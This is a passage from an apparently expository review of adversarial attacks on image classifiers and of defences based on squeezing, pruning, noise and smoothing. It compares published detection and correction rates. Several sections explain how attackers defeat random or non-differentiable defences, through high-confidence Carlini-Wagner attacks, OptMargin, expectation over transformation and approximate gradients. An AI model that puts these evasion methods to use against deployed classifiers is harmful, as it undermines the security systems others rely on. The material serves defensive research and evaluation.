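Samavatian and colleagues measured this loss directly in 2022. They used the Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net attacks on two ImageNet image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, and varied the confidence parameter, k. They then tested four existing defences on the attacked images. Approximate multipliers and the 2-in-1 accelerator, which switches precision at random, introduce errors in hardware, while feature squeezing and stochastic activation pruning work in software.

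### How squeezing and pruning work

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reasoned that images contain much more detail than a classifier needs, and that the surplus gives an attacker room to work in. Their defence simplifies the image before classifying it, in one of three ways:

- Bit-depth reduction leaves fewer levels of brightness. To keep i bits, it multiplies each pixel value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1 again. With one bit, every MNIST pixel becomes black or white, so an attack that raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 achieves nothing.
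- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated bright or dark pixels.
- Non-local means finds similar patches in a wider area of the image and averages them.

A median filter with a 2 × 2 window raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack from 0% to 87%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29%. Xu and colleagues built a detector rather than proposing a single squeezer such as this filter as a defence. For each squeezed version of an image, the detector sums the absolute differences between its softmax probabilities and those for the unsqueezed image over all classes. The largest sum is the image's score. The detector flags the image if this score exceeds a threshold, which they set so that at most 5% of clean images are flagged.

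Softmax saturation makes this detector vulnerable to deep attacks. If the network gives the wrong class a probability of almost 1 before squeezing and q after it, the score is 2(1 − q). Samavatian and colleagues retrained the detector for VGG16 and got a threshold of 1.022, so squeezing has to bring the wrong class's probability below 49% to cause an alarm. If squeezing cuts that class's margin from 40 logits to 10, the class still has a probability of at least 95.7% among a thousand classes. The score is then at most 0.09, which is too low to cause an alarm.

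Stochastic activation pruning adds randomness to the network rather than the image. On each run, it sets a random selection of activations in every layer to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. In the original design, larger activations are more likely to be kept, although Samavatian and colleagues describe them as less likely to be kept.

### The 2022 results

Most of the defences corrected weak and moderately strong attacks fairly well, but most correction rates fell below 20% as the Z-score of the largest logit rose. Squeezing corrected the most attacks, but required about four times as much computation as an undefended network. Detection rates were much higher than correction rates on weak attacks, but also fell below 50% once the Z-score passed 8. Squeezing was also better at detection than the other defences, though Samavatian and colleagues judged it inadequate against strong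 attacks.

The table covers one case, the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on VGG16. The attacker's target is "Next", the class that follows the correct one in Samavatian and colleagues' ordering. The pruning row gives correction rates and the other two rows give detection rates, so pruning can't be ranked against the others.

| Defence | What the figures count | k = 10 | k = 70 | False positives on clean images |
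|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic activation pruning | Correction | 45% | 0% | 58% |
| Feature squeezing | Detection | 84% | 6% | 6% |
| Approximate multiplier | Detection | 68% | 7% | 29% |

The mean softmax confidence of the attacked images was 100.0% at both settings, despite the difference in k.

Detection looks worse once false positives are counted. At k = 70, squeezing flagged attacked images no more often than clean ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart. The multiplier flagged an image when its errors changed the image's label, which happened for 29% of clean images but only 7% of attacked ones.

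For pruning, a false positive presumably means that the pruned network gave a clean image a different label. If that happened to 58% of clean images, only 42% kept their labels, and a correction rate of 45% at k = 10 was about the best pruning could have achieved. The weak attack, then, hardly reduced pruning's recovery, while the strong attack eliminated it. Even so, a defence that relabels most clean images is of little use against either attack.

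ResNet50 held up better than VGG16 when Samavatian and colleagues attacked it in the same way at k = 30 and k = 140. Pruning's correction rate fell from 45% to 21%, and squeezing's detection rate fell from 89% to 48%. The false-positive rate was 37% for pruning and 3% for squeezing. Squeezing could therefore still distinguish some attacked images from clean ones at twice the k at which it failed on VGG16. The multiplier had already failed at k = 30, where it flagged 11% of attacked images and 19% of clean ones, and at k = 140 it flagged no attacked images. The same k can mean different depths on the two networks, so these figures don't give a general rate at which recovery declines. Samavatian and colleagues responded by designing their own detector, DNNShield, to add more noise when the classifier is more confident.

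### Earlier sweeps

Samavatian and colleagues claim to be the first to show that high-confidence examples respond differently to approximation errors. That may be true for approximate hardware, but others had already published the same pattern for feature squeezing.

*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) tested Xu and colleagues' detector, with its original thresholds, on adversarial versions of 100 MNIST and 100 CIFAR-10 images. The tests started at an attack confidence of κ = 10, the value Xu and colleagues had used. An attack succeeded if the classifier mislabelled the image and the detector raised no alarm. On MNIST, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack never succeeded at κ = 10 but succeeded on 87% of images at κ = 40. The elastic-net attack's success rate rose from 24% to 97%.

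The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results for the Carlini-Wagner attack, with the mean L2 distortion in brackets. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong class. The targeted attacks aim for either the next class in the list or the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

| κ | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% (0.27) | 0% (0.37) | 0% (0.45) |
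| 30 | 78% (0.71) | 51% (0.90) | 6% (1.01) |
| 50 | 96% (1.42) | 98% (1.95) | 94% (2.13) |
| 70 | 100% (2.83) | 100% (4.71) | 100% (4.96) |

Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks to high confidence because a detector could otherwise reject them easily. But they measured confidence by softmax probability, which averaged over 97% on CIFAR-10 and over 99% on MNIST for their targeted Carlini-Wagner examples. Even at those probabilities, the logit margins could have been much larger.

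These are all detection results. The earlier evidence on correction comes from region-based classification, which Cao and Gong (2017) introduced in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*. The defence draws 1,000 random points from a hypercube around the image, classifies each one, and returns the most common label. Each pixel value can move by up to r. The defender chooses r by raising it in steps of 0.01 for as long as the vote is at least as accurate as the plain network on clean validation images. This gave an r of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on clean test images stayed at 99.4% and 90.1%.

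At κ = 0, the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack got its chosen label past the vote in 0.2% of attempts on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10. An extended version of the paper also tests higher values of κ, the attack's confidence setting. On MNIST, the attack succeeded every time once κ reached about 20, so the vote corrected nothing, and the mean distortion was 70% larger than at κ = 0. On CIFAR-10, a 100% success rate required twice the distortion.

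### Depth and distance rise together

On VGG16, raising k from 10 to 70 pushed the attacked images deeper into the wrong class, but it also raised their mean L2 distortion from 1.69 to 7.43. Although Samavatian and colleagues attribute the loss of recovery to confidence, their sweep can't rule out that the added distortion caused some or all of it. The other sweeps have the same problem, because raising κ always increases distortion along with confidence.

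A large margin in logits can't be a sufficient cause. Suppose someone multiplies all of a network's logits by ten. Every image keeps its label, with or without noise on the input, so the vote recovers exactly the same attacked images as before, even though every margin is now ten times larger. What matters is how large the margin is compared with the amount by which the noise changes it. (The Z-score has an advantage here, since multiplying all the logits by the same number leaves it unchanged.)

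Several results suggest that distance isn't sufficient either. In the κ = 30 row of Sharma and Chen's table, the required margin stays fixed while the distortion grows from 0.71 to 1.01, and the success rate falls from 78% to 6%. If distance protected an attack from squeezing, the success rate should have risen. The comparison is confounded, however, because the columns also differ in the target class, and an untargeted attack still counts as successful if squeezing moves the image from one wrong class to another.

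Cao and Gong increased distance more directly, by taking finished κ = 0 examples and lengthening each change along its own direction, without searching again for a better one. On MNIST, doubling the change worked best, and the target label won the vote 64% of the time. Longer changes did worse because they moved the image out of the target class and into another. The κ = 20 attack succeeded every time with changes only 1.7 times as long as the κ = 0 ones. Optimising a change for margin therefore helps an attacker more than lengthening it in its old direction.

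In some of Xu and colleagues' ImageNet results, though, the less confident adversarial examples were harder to correct. They compared two untargeted attacks: DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and the single-step fast gradient sign method. The fast gradient examples had a lower mean confidence, 64% against 80%, but a higher mean L2 distortion, 3.01 against 0.73. A 2 × 2 median filter raised accuracy to 72% on the DeepFool examples but only 22% on the fast gradient ones. The larger distortion could explain this, as could its pattern, since the fast gradient method changes nearly every pixel by the same amount. Mean softmax confidence is also a poor measure of depth, and a set of examples with a low average could include a few very deep ones.

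An experiment could separate the effect of depth, measured by the margin, from that of distance by attacking each image many times with the same target class. One series would fix the L2 distortion at, say, 4 and use margins of 5, 10 and 20. The other would hold the margin at 10 while the distortion grew. The standard Carlini-Wagner attack can't produce these examples because it looks for the shortest change that reaches each margin. It would need a loss that penalises margins above the chosen value as well as below it, and a constraint that keeps the image at a set distance from the original. The experimenter would then run all the examples through the same defence. If the defence corrected fewer examples as the margin rose in the first series, depth would matter in its own right, and likewise for distance in the second. No image can reach an arbitrarily large margin within a short distance,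 so the experimenter could compare only achievable combinations.

### Robust examples without a high confidence setting

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker can defeat region-based classification with κ still set to 0. Their attack, OptMargin, searches for an image that stays in the wrong class when it moves. It adds 19 fixed shifts of equal size, in random directions at right angles to each other, and computes the Carlini-Wagner penalty at each shifted copy and at the image itself. It then minimises

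‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ₁(x′) + … + ℓ₂₀(x′))

where ℓᵢ is the penalty at the i-th point. With κ = 0, the network only has to misclassify each of the 20 points, by however little. A random disturbance of similar size is then likely to land among points that are also misclassified.

He and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change, which is the L2 distortion divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. The table uses a pixel scale of 0 to 1 for MNIST and 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy is the share of attacked images that the vote labelled correctly, out of 100.

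| Attack | MNIST distortion | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 distortion | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.073 | 95% | 0.82 | 71% |
| OptMargin, κ = 0 | 0.158 | 1% | 1.13 | 5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 40 | 0.214 | not tested | 2.86 | not tested |

On CIFAR-10, OptMargin reduced the vote's accuracy from 71% to 5% with a 37% increase in distortion. Raising κ to 40 would have required about three and a half times the original distortion. The OptMargin result doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of distance, because both probably grew. An image whose whole neighbourhood lies in the wrong class will normally have some margin, and He and colleagues don't report how large it was. But the result shows that an attacker can defeat the vote without a margin of 40 logits or the distortion that comes with it. OptMargin needs less distortion because its designers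 knew how the vote worked, whereas raising κ requires no such knowledge.

He et al. also moved outwards from attacked images in small steps along many random directions, recording where the label changed and to which class. On MNIST they used 784 directions and followed each one both ways. From a typical κ = 0 example, a small change in nearly every direction led back into the original class. A flat boundary couldn't produce this, because if one direction leads across it, the opposite direction leads away. This is more direct evidence for a curved boundary than the recovery rates in Dziedzic and Krishnan's experiments.

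Around OptMargin examples, the boundary was further away in many directions. On MNIST, the original class was also less common among the neighbouring classes, so noise strong enough to move an image out of the wrong class might move it into another wrong class. Clean images still tolerated more random noise than OptMargin examples did. Boundary distance and neighbouring classes describe the obstacle to recovery better than κ or L2 distortion does, because they show how far noise must move an image and which label it then gets.

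### What depth costs in visible change

A deeper attack is useful only if people still see the original object. On ImageNet the added distortion is modest. The L2 distortion of 7.43 at k = 70 is spread over about 150,000 pixel values, so the root-mean-square change is about 5 of the usual 255 steps, compared with 1 step at k = 10. The largest change to any pixel value was much greater, averaging 24% of the full range at k = 70, up from 7% at k = 10.

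Small images of digits have less room for hidden changes. Cao and Gong found that many of their MNIST examples at κ = 20 no longer clearly showed the original digit, including a 2 pushed towards 9 and a 4 pushed towards 0. If a 4 has really turned into a 0, the classifier is right to call it a 0 and the attack has failed, so the true success rate was below 100%. Sharma and Chen judged that elastic-net examples at κ = 30 had minimal visual distortion on MNIST, although the changes were more apparent when the attack aimed at the least likely class. Each pair of researchers relied on their own inspection of a small sample, and they looked at different attacks, so the two judgements don't necessarily conflict.

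In *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, Matyasko and Chau (2018) trained a digit classifier alongside a second network, the critic, which learns to distinguish attacked images from real images of the attacker's target class. Training rewards the classifier when adversarial examples made against it fool the critic, so an attacker should be able to turn a 1 into a 7 only by making it look like a 7. Matyasko and Chau then ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on this classifier until the wrong class reached 95% confidence. The attack added a top stroke to turn a 1 into a 7 and removed the top stroke to turn a 7 into a 1. Annotators recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk found the attacked images visually confusing.

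With ten classes, 95% confidence corresponds to a margin of only 3 to 5 logits. Matyasko and Chau's attack changed what people saw even at this small margin, while on VGG16 an attack with k = 70 could keep the average change to a few brightness steps. But Matyasko and Chau trained their classifier to make attacks change what people see, so we can't use their result to judge how visible a high-margin attack is on an ordinary network.

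He and colleagues measured how much more an attack must change an image as κ rises on networks hardened by adversarial training, meaning they were trained on images attacked with PGD. On the hardened CIFAR-10 network, the mean change was 3.83 steps out of 255 at κ = 0 and 37.4 steps at κ = 40. Even then, the attack reached the required margin on only 73% of images, and on only 28% for the hardened MNIST network. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the same increase in κ raised the mean change from 0.82 to 2.86 steps.

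Adversarial training thus made a margin of 40 logits very hard to reach, but it did little to protect the vote. He et al. also combined adversarial training with region-based classification on CIFAR-10, and the combination labelled 86% of clean images and 79% of the κ = 0 examples correctly. It labelled 5% of the OptMargin examples correctly, although their mean change of 4.08 steps was only 7% larger than that of the κ = 0 examples.

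## Can stronger random noise restore the original label?

In most of those experiments, the defender fixed the noise and the attacker then raised κ. The defender could respond by raising the noise too. Dziedzic and Krishnan tried this on one ImageNet photograph. They attacked it with the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack, then classified 100 copies of the attacked image with Gaussian noise added at each noise level. They counted how many copies got the original label, the wrong label from the attack, and any other label.

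As the noise grew, the predictions moved from the wrong label to the original one and then to a third class. Weak noise leaves the image in the wrong class, and very strong noise hides too much of the photograph for the network to classify it correctly.

Dziedzic and Krishnan repeated the test with attacks that distorted the image more. The range of Gaussian noise levels that recovered the original label was fairly wide when the attacked image was very close to the original. It shrank as the distance increased, until no amount of Gaussian noise recovered the label. They describe even these larger distortions as imperceptible.

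These plots follow one image on one network, ResNet-50. They also vary the attack's distortion, not κ, so they don't show at what confidence the window closes. Dziedzic and Krishnan found a similar window in fetal electrocardiograms, where perturbing the recording worked as a defence only when the perturbation's L2 distortion was between 0.7 and 1.6.

### How much the window varies between images

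An older experiment used many more images, but only weak attacks. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear classifier and a convolutional network for MNIST digits, and OverFeat, a 2013 ImageNet network. They searched for the smallest distortion that produced a chosen wrong label, then classified 100 noisy copies of each image at each noise level. The noise variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the attacker's pixel changes.

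Moving all the images out of the wrong class took noise considerably stronger than the attack's distortion, especially on OverFeat. Some images lost the wrong label under slight noise, while others rarely lost it. When the noise on OverFeat was about as strong as the attack, almost every image either kept the wrong label in all 100 noisy copies or lost it in all of them. A single noise strength is therefore unlikely to suit every attacked image, even when the attacker used the same method on all of them.

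The linear classifier's flat boundaries limit how often noise can undo an attack. A little noise returned more attacked digits to the correct class on the linear classifier than on the convolutional network, but under heavy noise, more of the linear classifier's digits still had the wrong label. This would be expected if noise quickly brings the chance of return across a flat boundary close to one half but can't raise it further.

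### What the noise costs on clean images

The upper end of the window depends on how much noise the classifier tolerates on any image, attacked or not. Dziedzic and Krishnan measured this on CIFAR-10 by adding uniform noise to clean images. Noise that changes each pixel value by a random amount between −B and B has an L2 length of about 32B.

| B | Approximate L2 length | Accuracy on clean images |
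|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 93.56% |
| 0.009 | 0.3 | 93.52% |
| 0.03 | 1.0 | 92.59% |
| 0.07 | 2.2 | 85.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 70.67% |

Dziedzic and Krishnan treat these figures as an upper bound on accuracy under attack, because the noise causes these errors even in images nobody has attacked. An attacked image is unlikely to be easier to classify than the clean one, although the bound is not mathematically guaranteed.

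As attacks get deeper, undoing them soon takes more noise than this classifier can tolerate. In Sharma and Chen's experiments, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 70 moved CIFAR-10 images by 2.83 on average. If the noise has to be considerably longer than the attack, as it did in Tabacof and Valle's experiments, it would be longer than 3.2, where accuracy has already fallen to 70.67%. The curved-boundary approximation leads to a similar conclusion, because the noise it requires grows with the square root of the margin. If B = 0.03 were just enough to undo a margin of 2 logits, a margin of 20 would require B ≈ 0.095. Both estimates are rough because they combine results from different networks.

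Cao and Gong kept their noise weak enough to avoid losing accuracy on clean images. Noise strong enough to recover the MNIST digits that defeated their vote at κ of about 20 would have reduced accuracy on clean digits, and there might have been no strength that recovered them.

*Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to the input and hidden layers of a convolutional network recovered more than 35% of adversarial examples, and that a Gaussian blur recovered more than 50%. But both methods raised the error on clean images by about 3%, and neither reduced the error on adversarial images to the level on clean images.

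Blur may also work where random noise doesn't. *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes an attack that stops YOLO, an object detector, from finding a person in a photograph. Gaussian noise was ineffective, but a 3 × 3 blur raised the detector's average confidence by 0.628 on attacked images and lowered it by less than 0.01 on unmodified ones. The test used only 35 images, so it is weak evidence against Dziedzic and Krishnan's finding that the type of disturbance hardly matters. It still suggests that an attack that survives random noise may not survive every other change to the image.

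### Training with noise

A classifier can tolerate much more noise if it was trained with that noise. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2018) add Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer during both training and inference. To classify an image, their system runs the network several times with fresh noise, adds up the softmax probabilities and picks the class with the largest total.

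Let p_ε(y) be the probability that the network gives to the correct label y under noise ε. Training minimises the average of −log p_ε(y) over the noise. By Jensen's inequality,

E[−log p_ε(y)] ≥ −log E[p_ε(y)]

The right-hand side is the loss of the averaged prediction. Training therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the whole ensemble, although each training step uses only one noise draw.

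For small noise, we can also write the average loss as approximately

L + (σ²/2) tr(∇²L)

where L is the loss without noise and ∇²L is its Hessian with respect to the noise. Training with noise penalises a loss that curves upwards around the training images, which makes their correct labels more stable. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the loss can change. That step assumes that the loss is convex, which is not generally true of deep networks.

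Greater stability on clean images should raise the upper end of the recovery window. But the training images contain only random noise, not adversarial perturbations, so this objective doesn't directly make a wrong label easier to change. If the lower end of the window also rises, the defender gains less than the improved noise tolerance suggests.

Training with noise makes a network much more tolerant of it. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.2 at the input and 0.1 before every later convolutional layer. When they added noise only at test time, to a network trained without it, accuracy was about 20% even with no attack. With noise in both training and testing, accuracy was still 90% under a weak attack. Noise in training alone gave less protection. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) similarly requires noise at test time, and notes that an earlier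 proposal to improve robustness by training on noisy images had proved ineffective.

Dziedzic and Krishnan found the same dependence on training when they added noise to a network's weights. At σ = 0.01, accuracy on clean images hardly changed, but the network was no more robust. At σ = 0.02, a network trained without the noise did no better than chance. A network trained with it still worked at σ = 0.07 and was more robust, though less accurate on clean images. They estimate that training with the noise becomes necessary once the noise is about as large as the standard deviation of the values it is added to.

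Noise in the activations worked much better than noise in the weights. According to Dziedzic and Krishnan, the network can tolerate more noise in the activations because they are about ten times as numerous as the weights and have standard deviations about ten times larger. Adding noise to every layer also gave more protection than adding it only at the input or only in the internal layers.

### What repeated draws can add

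One noisy run may return the wrong label by chance, so defenders often combine the results of several runs. Suppose there are only two labels, and each run independently has the same probability of returning the correct one. A majority vote then returns the correct label at the following rates.

| Chance that one run is correct | Vote over 15 runs | Vote over 101 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 98% |
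| 40% | 21% | 2% |

If 40% of the noisy copies get the correct label, 35% the attacker's and 25% a third label, a large enough vote will almost always be correct. But if strong noise moves most copies into the third class, the vote will return that class no matter how many copies the defender adds.

Liu and colleagues found that combining runs helped against weak attacks and hurt against strong ones. They controlled the strength of the Carlini-Wagner attack with c, the weight it gives to changing the label relative to keeping the distortion small. When c was below 0.4, combining 50 runs was about 8 percentage points more accurate than using a single run. When c was above 1, where the average distortion exceeded 0.93, combining runs was less accurate than using a single run. They suggest that a strong attack makes most noisy runs wrong, while an individual run can still be right by chance.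 This is of little practical use, because the defender can't tell which runs are right.

Tabacof and Valle's results on OverFeat suggest that voting often makes little difference. If all 100 copies of an image get the same label, right or wrong, voting gives the same result as a single copy. Voting is most useful near the ends of the recovery window, where the copies disagree. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving after about ten runs.

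### Does training with noise help against deep attacks?

The main results for Random Self-Ensemble look impressive at first. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 under the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack.

| c | With Random Self-Ensemble | Without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.00% | 30.38% |
| 0.03 | 86.06% | 8.93% |
| 0.06 | 79.44% | 5.06% |
| 0.1 | 67.19% | 3.56% |
| 0.2 | 34.75% | 2.19% |

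These figures measure how often the defence prevented a successful attack, not how often noise returned an adversarial example to its correct class. The attack took the noise into account by searching for adversarial examples against the noisy network itself. Liu and colleagues counted an image as correct if the network classified the clean version correctly and the attack failed to find an adversarial example within a certain distortion. The 67.19% at c = 0.1 therefore can't be used as the rate at which noise would correct finished adversarial examples. Raising c is also different from raising κ, because it allows more distortion without requiring a larger margin.

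Randomized smoothing, which also trains with noise, can restore the original label of some high-confidence examples. If its vote labels a clean image correctly, it is guaranteed to give the same label to any adversarial version within the certified radius, whatever that version's κ.

Deep examples, however, are usually further from the original image. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, Cohen and colleagues' procedure can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ. To cover the mean distortion of the Carlini-Wagner attack on VGG16, σ would have to be at least 0.44 at k = 10 and 1.95 at k = 70. At σ = 1, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier already misclassified most clean images. Noise might still correct some images beyond the certified radius, but without a guarantee.

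More recent results show the same loss of accuracy, even with classifiers trained on noisy images. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) tests Cohen and colleagues' method on a variant of CIFAR-10. At the smallest input size, accuracy on clean images falls from 79% at σ = 0.12 to 63.6% at σ = 0.5, 48% at σ = 1 and 38.6% at σ = 1.5. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) reports that the same method's certified accuracy falls from 83% to 4% as the allowed L2 attack grows. Its own method varies the noise between pixels, usually learning weaker noise for the key area of the image. This could let a defender use more noise in total before the object becomes unrecognisable.

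### Dislodging the wrong label is easier than restoring the right one

Noise can move an image out of the attacker's class without returning it to the original one. Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021) measured both outcomes in *Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*. Undervolting means running a chip slightly below its safe voltage, which causes occasional errors in its calculations. They simulated these errors on VGG16 and compared the original network with one briefly retrained with the errors present.

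The table covers four attacks aimed at the least likely class. The errors flip half the bits in each affected value. An attack counts as dislodged if the errors changed the network's label, and as corrected if the new label was the right one.

| Network | Clean images still correct | Attacks dislodged | Attacks corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4% | 100% | 13–23% |
| Retrained with errors | 93.04% | 100% | 48–73% |

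On the original network, the errors always removed the attacker's label, but in 77% to 87% of cases they replaced it with another wrong one. Retraining did not change how often the attacker's label disappeared, but the retrained network recovered the correct label several times as often and was more accurate on clean images. This supports the idea that training with noise raises the upper limit of the recovery window, because the network must still recognise the original object through the noise after the wrong label is gone.

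Majumdar and colleagues varied the error rate but not the attack's confidence. The mean distortions of most of their targeted attacks match those of attacks that Samavatian and colleagues later ran on the same network at k = 5 and k = 10, so the images were probably the same. We can therefore infer little from these correction rates about attacks at k = 70. Low confidence didn't guarantee recovery. Examples from the single-step fast gradient method had a mean confidence of only 64%, but even the retrained network corrected just 5% of them.

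### Is full recovery less likely even with more noise?

*DNNShield* argues that even if a defender increases the noise, "full recovery of strong adversarials is less likely", so defenders should concentrate on detection. "Less likely" is ambiguous here. It might mean that strong attacks are harder to undo than weak ones, or that recovery is harder than detection, and there is good evidence for both. It could also mean that adding noise makes recovery from a strong attack less likely.

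A schematic drawing in the same paper contradicts that last reading. It shows a high-confidence example deep inside the wrong class, surrounded by a circle that represents the possible effects of noise. A larger circle reaches the original class, and Samavatian and colleagues write that more error makes recovery more likely. They object that the same error would also change the labels of clean images. The drawing is two-dimensional and isn't based on measured distances, so it can't show whether any noise level would restore a real image's original label without also changing the labels of clean images.

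Their correction rates come from defences whose noise they did not increase to match the attack. In another experiment on VGG16, they varied the noise by injecting errors into the activation layers, but they reported only detection and false positives. At fixed error rates below 50%, they detected very few attacks. At an error rate of 100%, they detected many, but the false-positive rate was 80%.

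In their other comparisons, Samavatian and colleagues counted an attack as detected when its label changed. If they did the same here, every corrected example was also detected, so correction must have been very rare at error rates below 50%. At a 100% error rate, only 20% of clean images would have kept their labels, so the network was unlikely to recover the original labels of many attacked images. Any useful recovery would have to occur between those two rates, where they didn't report correction.

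The experiments in this table each cover a different part of the question.

| Experiment | Noise strength | Attack strength | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabacof and Valle | Varied | Smallest distortion only | Original, attacker's and other labels |
| Dziedzic and Krishnan, one image | Varied | Distortion varied | Original, attacker's and other labels |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Varied | Several attacks, confidence not varied | Detection and correction |
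| Samavatian and colleagues, existing defences | Not matched to the attack | Confidence varied | Detection and correction |
| Samavatian and colleagues, injected errors | Varied | Not reported by confidence | Detection and false positives |

None of these studies varies both noise and confidence while counting how many images get their original labels back. To test the claim about full recovery, an experimenter would have to find the best noise strength for each confidence level κ and report the accuracy on clean images at that strength.

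The best evidence that random noise can sometimes undo a deep attack comes from Samavatian and colleagues' tests of stochastic activation pruning on ResNet50. At k = 140, the pruning corrected 16% to 21% of the Carlini-Wagner L2 and elastic-net L1 examples, depending on the attack and its target. They did not adjust the pruning for the attack's confidence, so a better choice of noise might have corrected more. But the pruning already caused many false positives on clean images, which leaves little room to make it stronger. On VGG16, it recovered nothing at k = 70.

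## What if the attacker plans for the noise?

An attacker who knows that a defence adds noise can search for an image that still gets the wrong label with the noise added, which is more precise than raising κ. The attacker only needs to know the distribution of the noise, not the random draw the defence will make.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning the gradient was missing, random or numerically useless. Gradient-based attacks failed on these defences even though adversarial examples still existed. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

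### Averaging over the noise

A random defence produces a different gradient on every run. An attack that uses one run per step may follow a direction that suits one noise draw and fails on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the average over many draws instead. Applied to the Carlini-Wagner attack, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · E[f(t(x′))]

where t is a random transformation, such as adding Gaussian noise, and E is the average over the draws of t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling:

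1. Draw n samples of the noise, say 20, and apply each one to a copy of the current image.
2. Run the network on all the copies and compute the gradient of the attack's penalty for each.
3. Average these gradients, add the gradient of the distortion term, and change the image by a small step.
4. Draw fresh noise and repeat.

Averaging the gradient over n draws divides its random error by the square root of n, so 20 draws leave about 22% of the error of a single draw. Errors also partly cancel from one step to the next. At 20 draws per step, an attack of 100 steps uses 2,000 draws in total.

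The penalty averaged over the random pre-processing is a fixed function of the image, so the attacker can minimise it like any other. Estimating its gradient takes more computation because of the randomness. Once the attacker uses enough random draws, any remaining protection has to come from the averaged classifier being harder to fool than the plain one.

An attacker who plans for the noise can defeat several of these defences completely. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% for stochastic activation pruning on CIFAR-10 and for random resizing and padding on ImageNet, changing each pixel value by at most about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Pruning had corrected some very high-confidence examples on ResNet50, but the attacker in those tests didn't know the model used pruning.

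Networks trained with noise resist such attacks better. Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked Random Self-Ensemble using PGD with ten EOT draws. Accuracy was about 10% lower than under ordinary PGD, and additional draws helped the attack less and less. They conclude that the noise still hides useful gradients from the attacker. But training with noise may also have made the averaged classifier harder to fool, in which case some of the remaining accuracy reflects real robustness.

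### Steps without a usable gradient

Averaging doesn't help if each gradient is zero. For example, rounding every pixel value to 0 or 1 removes any change that keeps a pixel below 0.5, so the gradient for that pixel is zero. The pixel still matters, because its rounded value jumps to 1 at 0.5.

Athalye and colleagues get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack runs the defence exactly as it is on the forward pass, then replaces the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in when it computes the gradient. If the defence g returns an image close to its input, the simplest stand-in is to pretend that g changes nothing:

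∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

In the rounding example, the attacker rounds the image, computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to the rounded image, and uses that gradient to update the unrounded one. A pixel may move from 0.1 to 0.4 over several steps without changing the rounded image, then cross 0.5 and round to 1 instead of 0. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but it is good enough over many steps to produce an adversarial example.

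The stand-in belongs only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack failed or became many times less effective, because it was then targeting a different system from the real one.

Dziedzic and Krishnan used approximate gradients of this kind against frequency compression. On a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10, the compression kept accuracy as high as 50% against an attacker who ignored it, at an L2 distortion of 0.4. When the attacker accounted for the compression, accuracy fell to 0%. If a defence is both random and impossible to differentiate, the attacker can combine the two techniques by averaging the approximate gradients over many draws.

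### How averaging pushes an image deeper

An EOT attack moves the image away from the decision boundary even with κ set to 0. A search without noise would settle at the boundary, but about half of the noisy copies of an image on a flat boundary still get the original label, and each of them adds to the penalty.

For a flat boundary, the averaged penalty pushes the image inwards with a strength proportional to the share of noisy copies that still get the original label. That share shrinks quickly as the image moves further in. The attack stops when this push no longer outweighs the penalty for extra distortion. A larger c moves the stopping point deeper.

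We can calculate how far into the wrong class's region the image must be for 99% of its noisy copies to get the wrong label. The figures below use the earlier invented values, a slope of 10 logits per unit of distance and either no curvature or a trace of −400.

| Noise σ | Margin needed, flat boundary | Margin needed, tr H = −400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.15 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.30 | 7.0 | 25.0 |

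On the curved boundary, the attack needs a margin of σ²|tr H|/2 to offset the average loss from noise, plus 2.33σ‖g‖ to cover the variation between draws. An attacker who plans for stronger noise therefore needs a larger margin. This result is calculated rather than measured on real EOT examples. A real attack could reach the same 99% with a smaller margin by finding a place where the boundary bends less or where noise hardly changes the logits.

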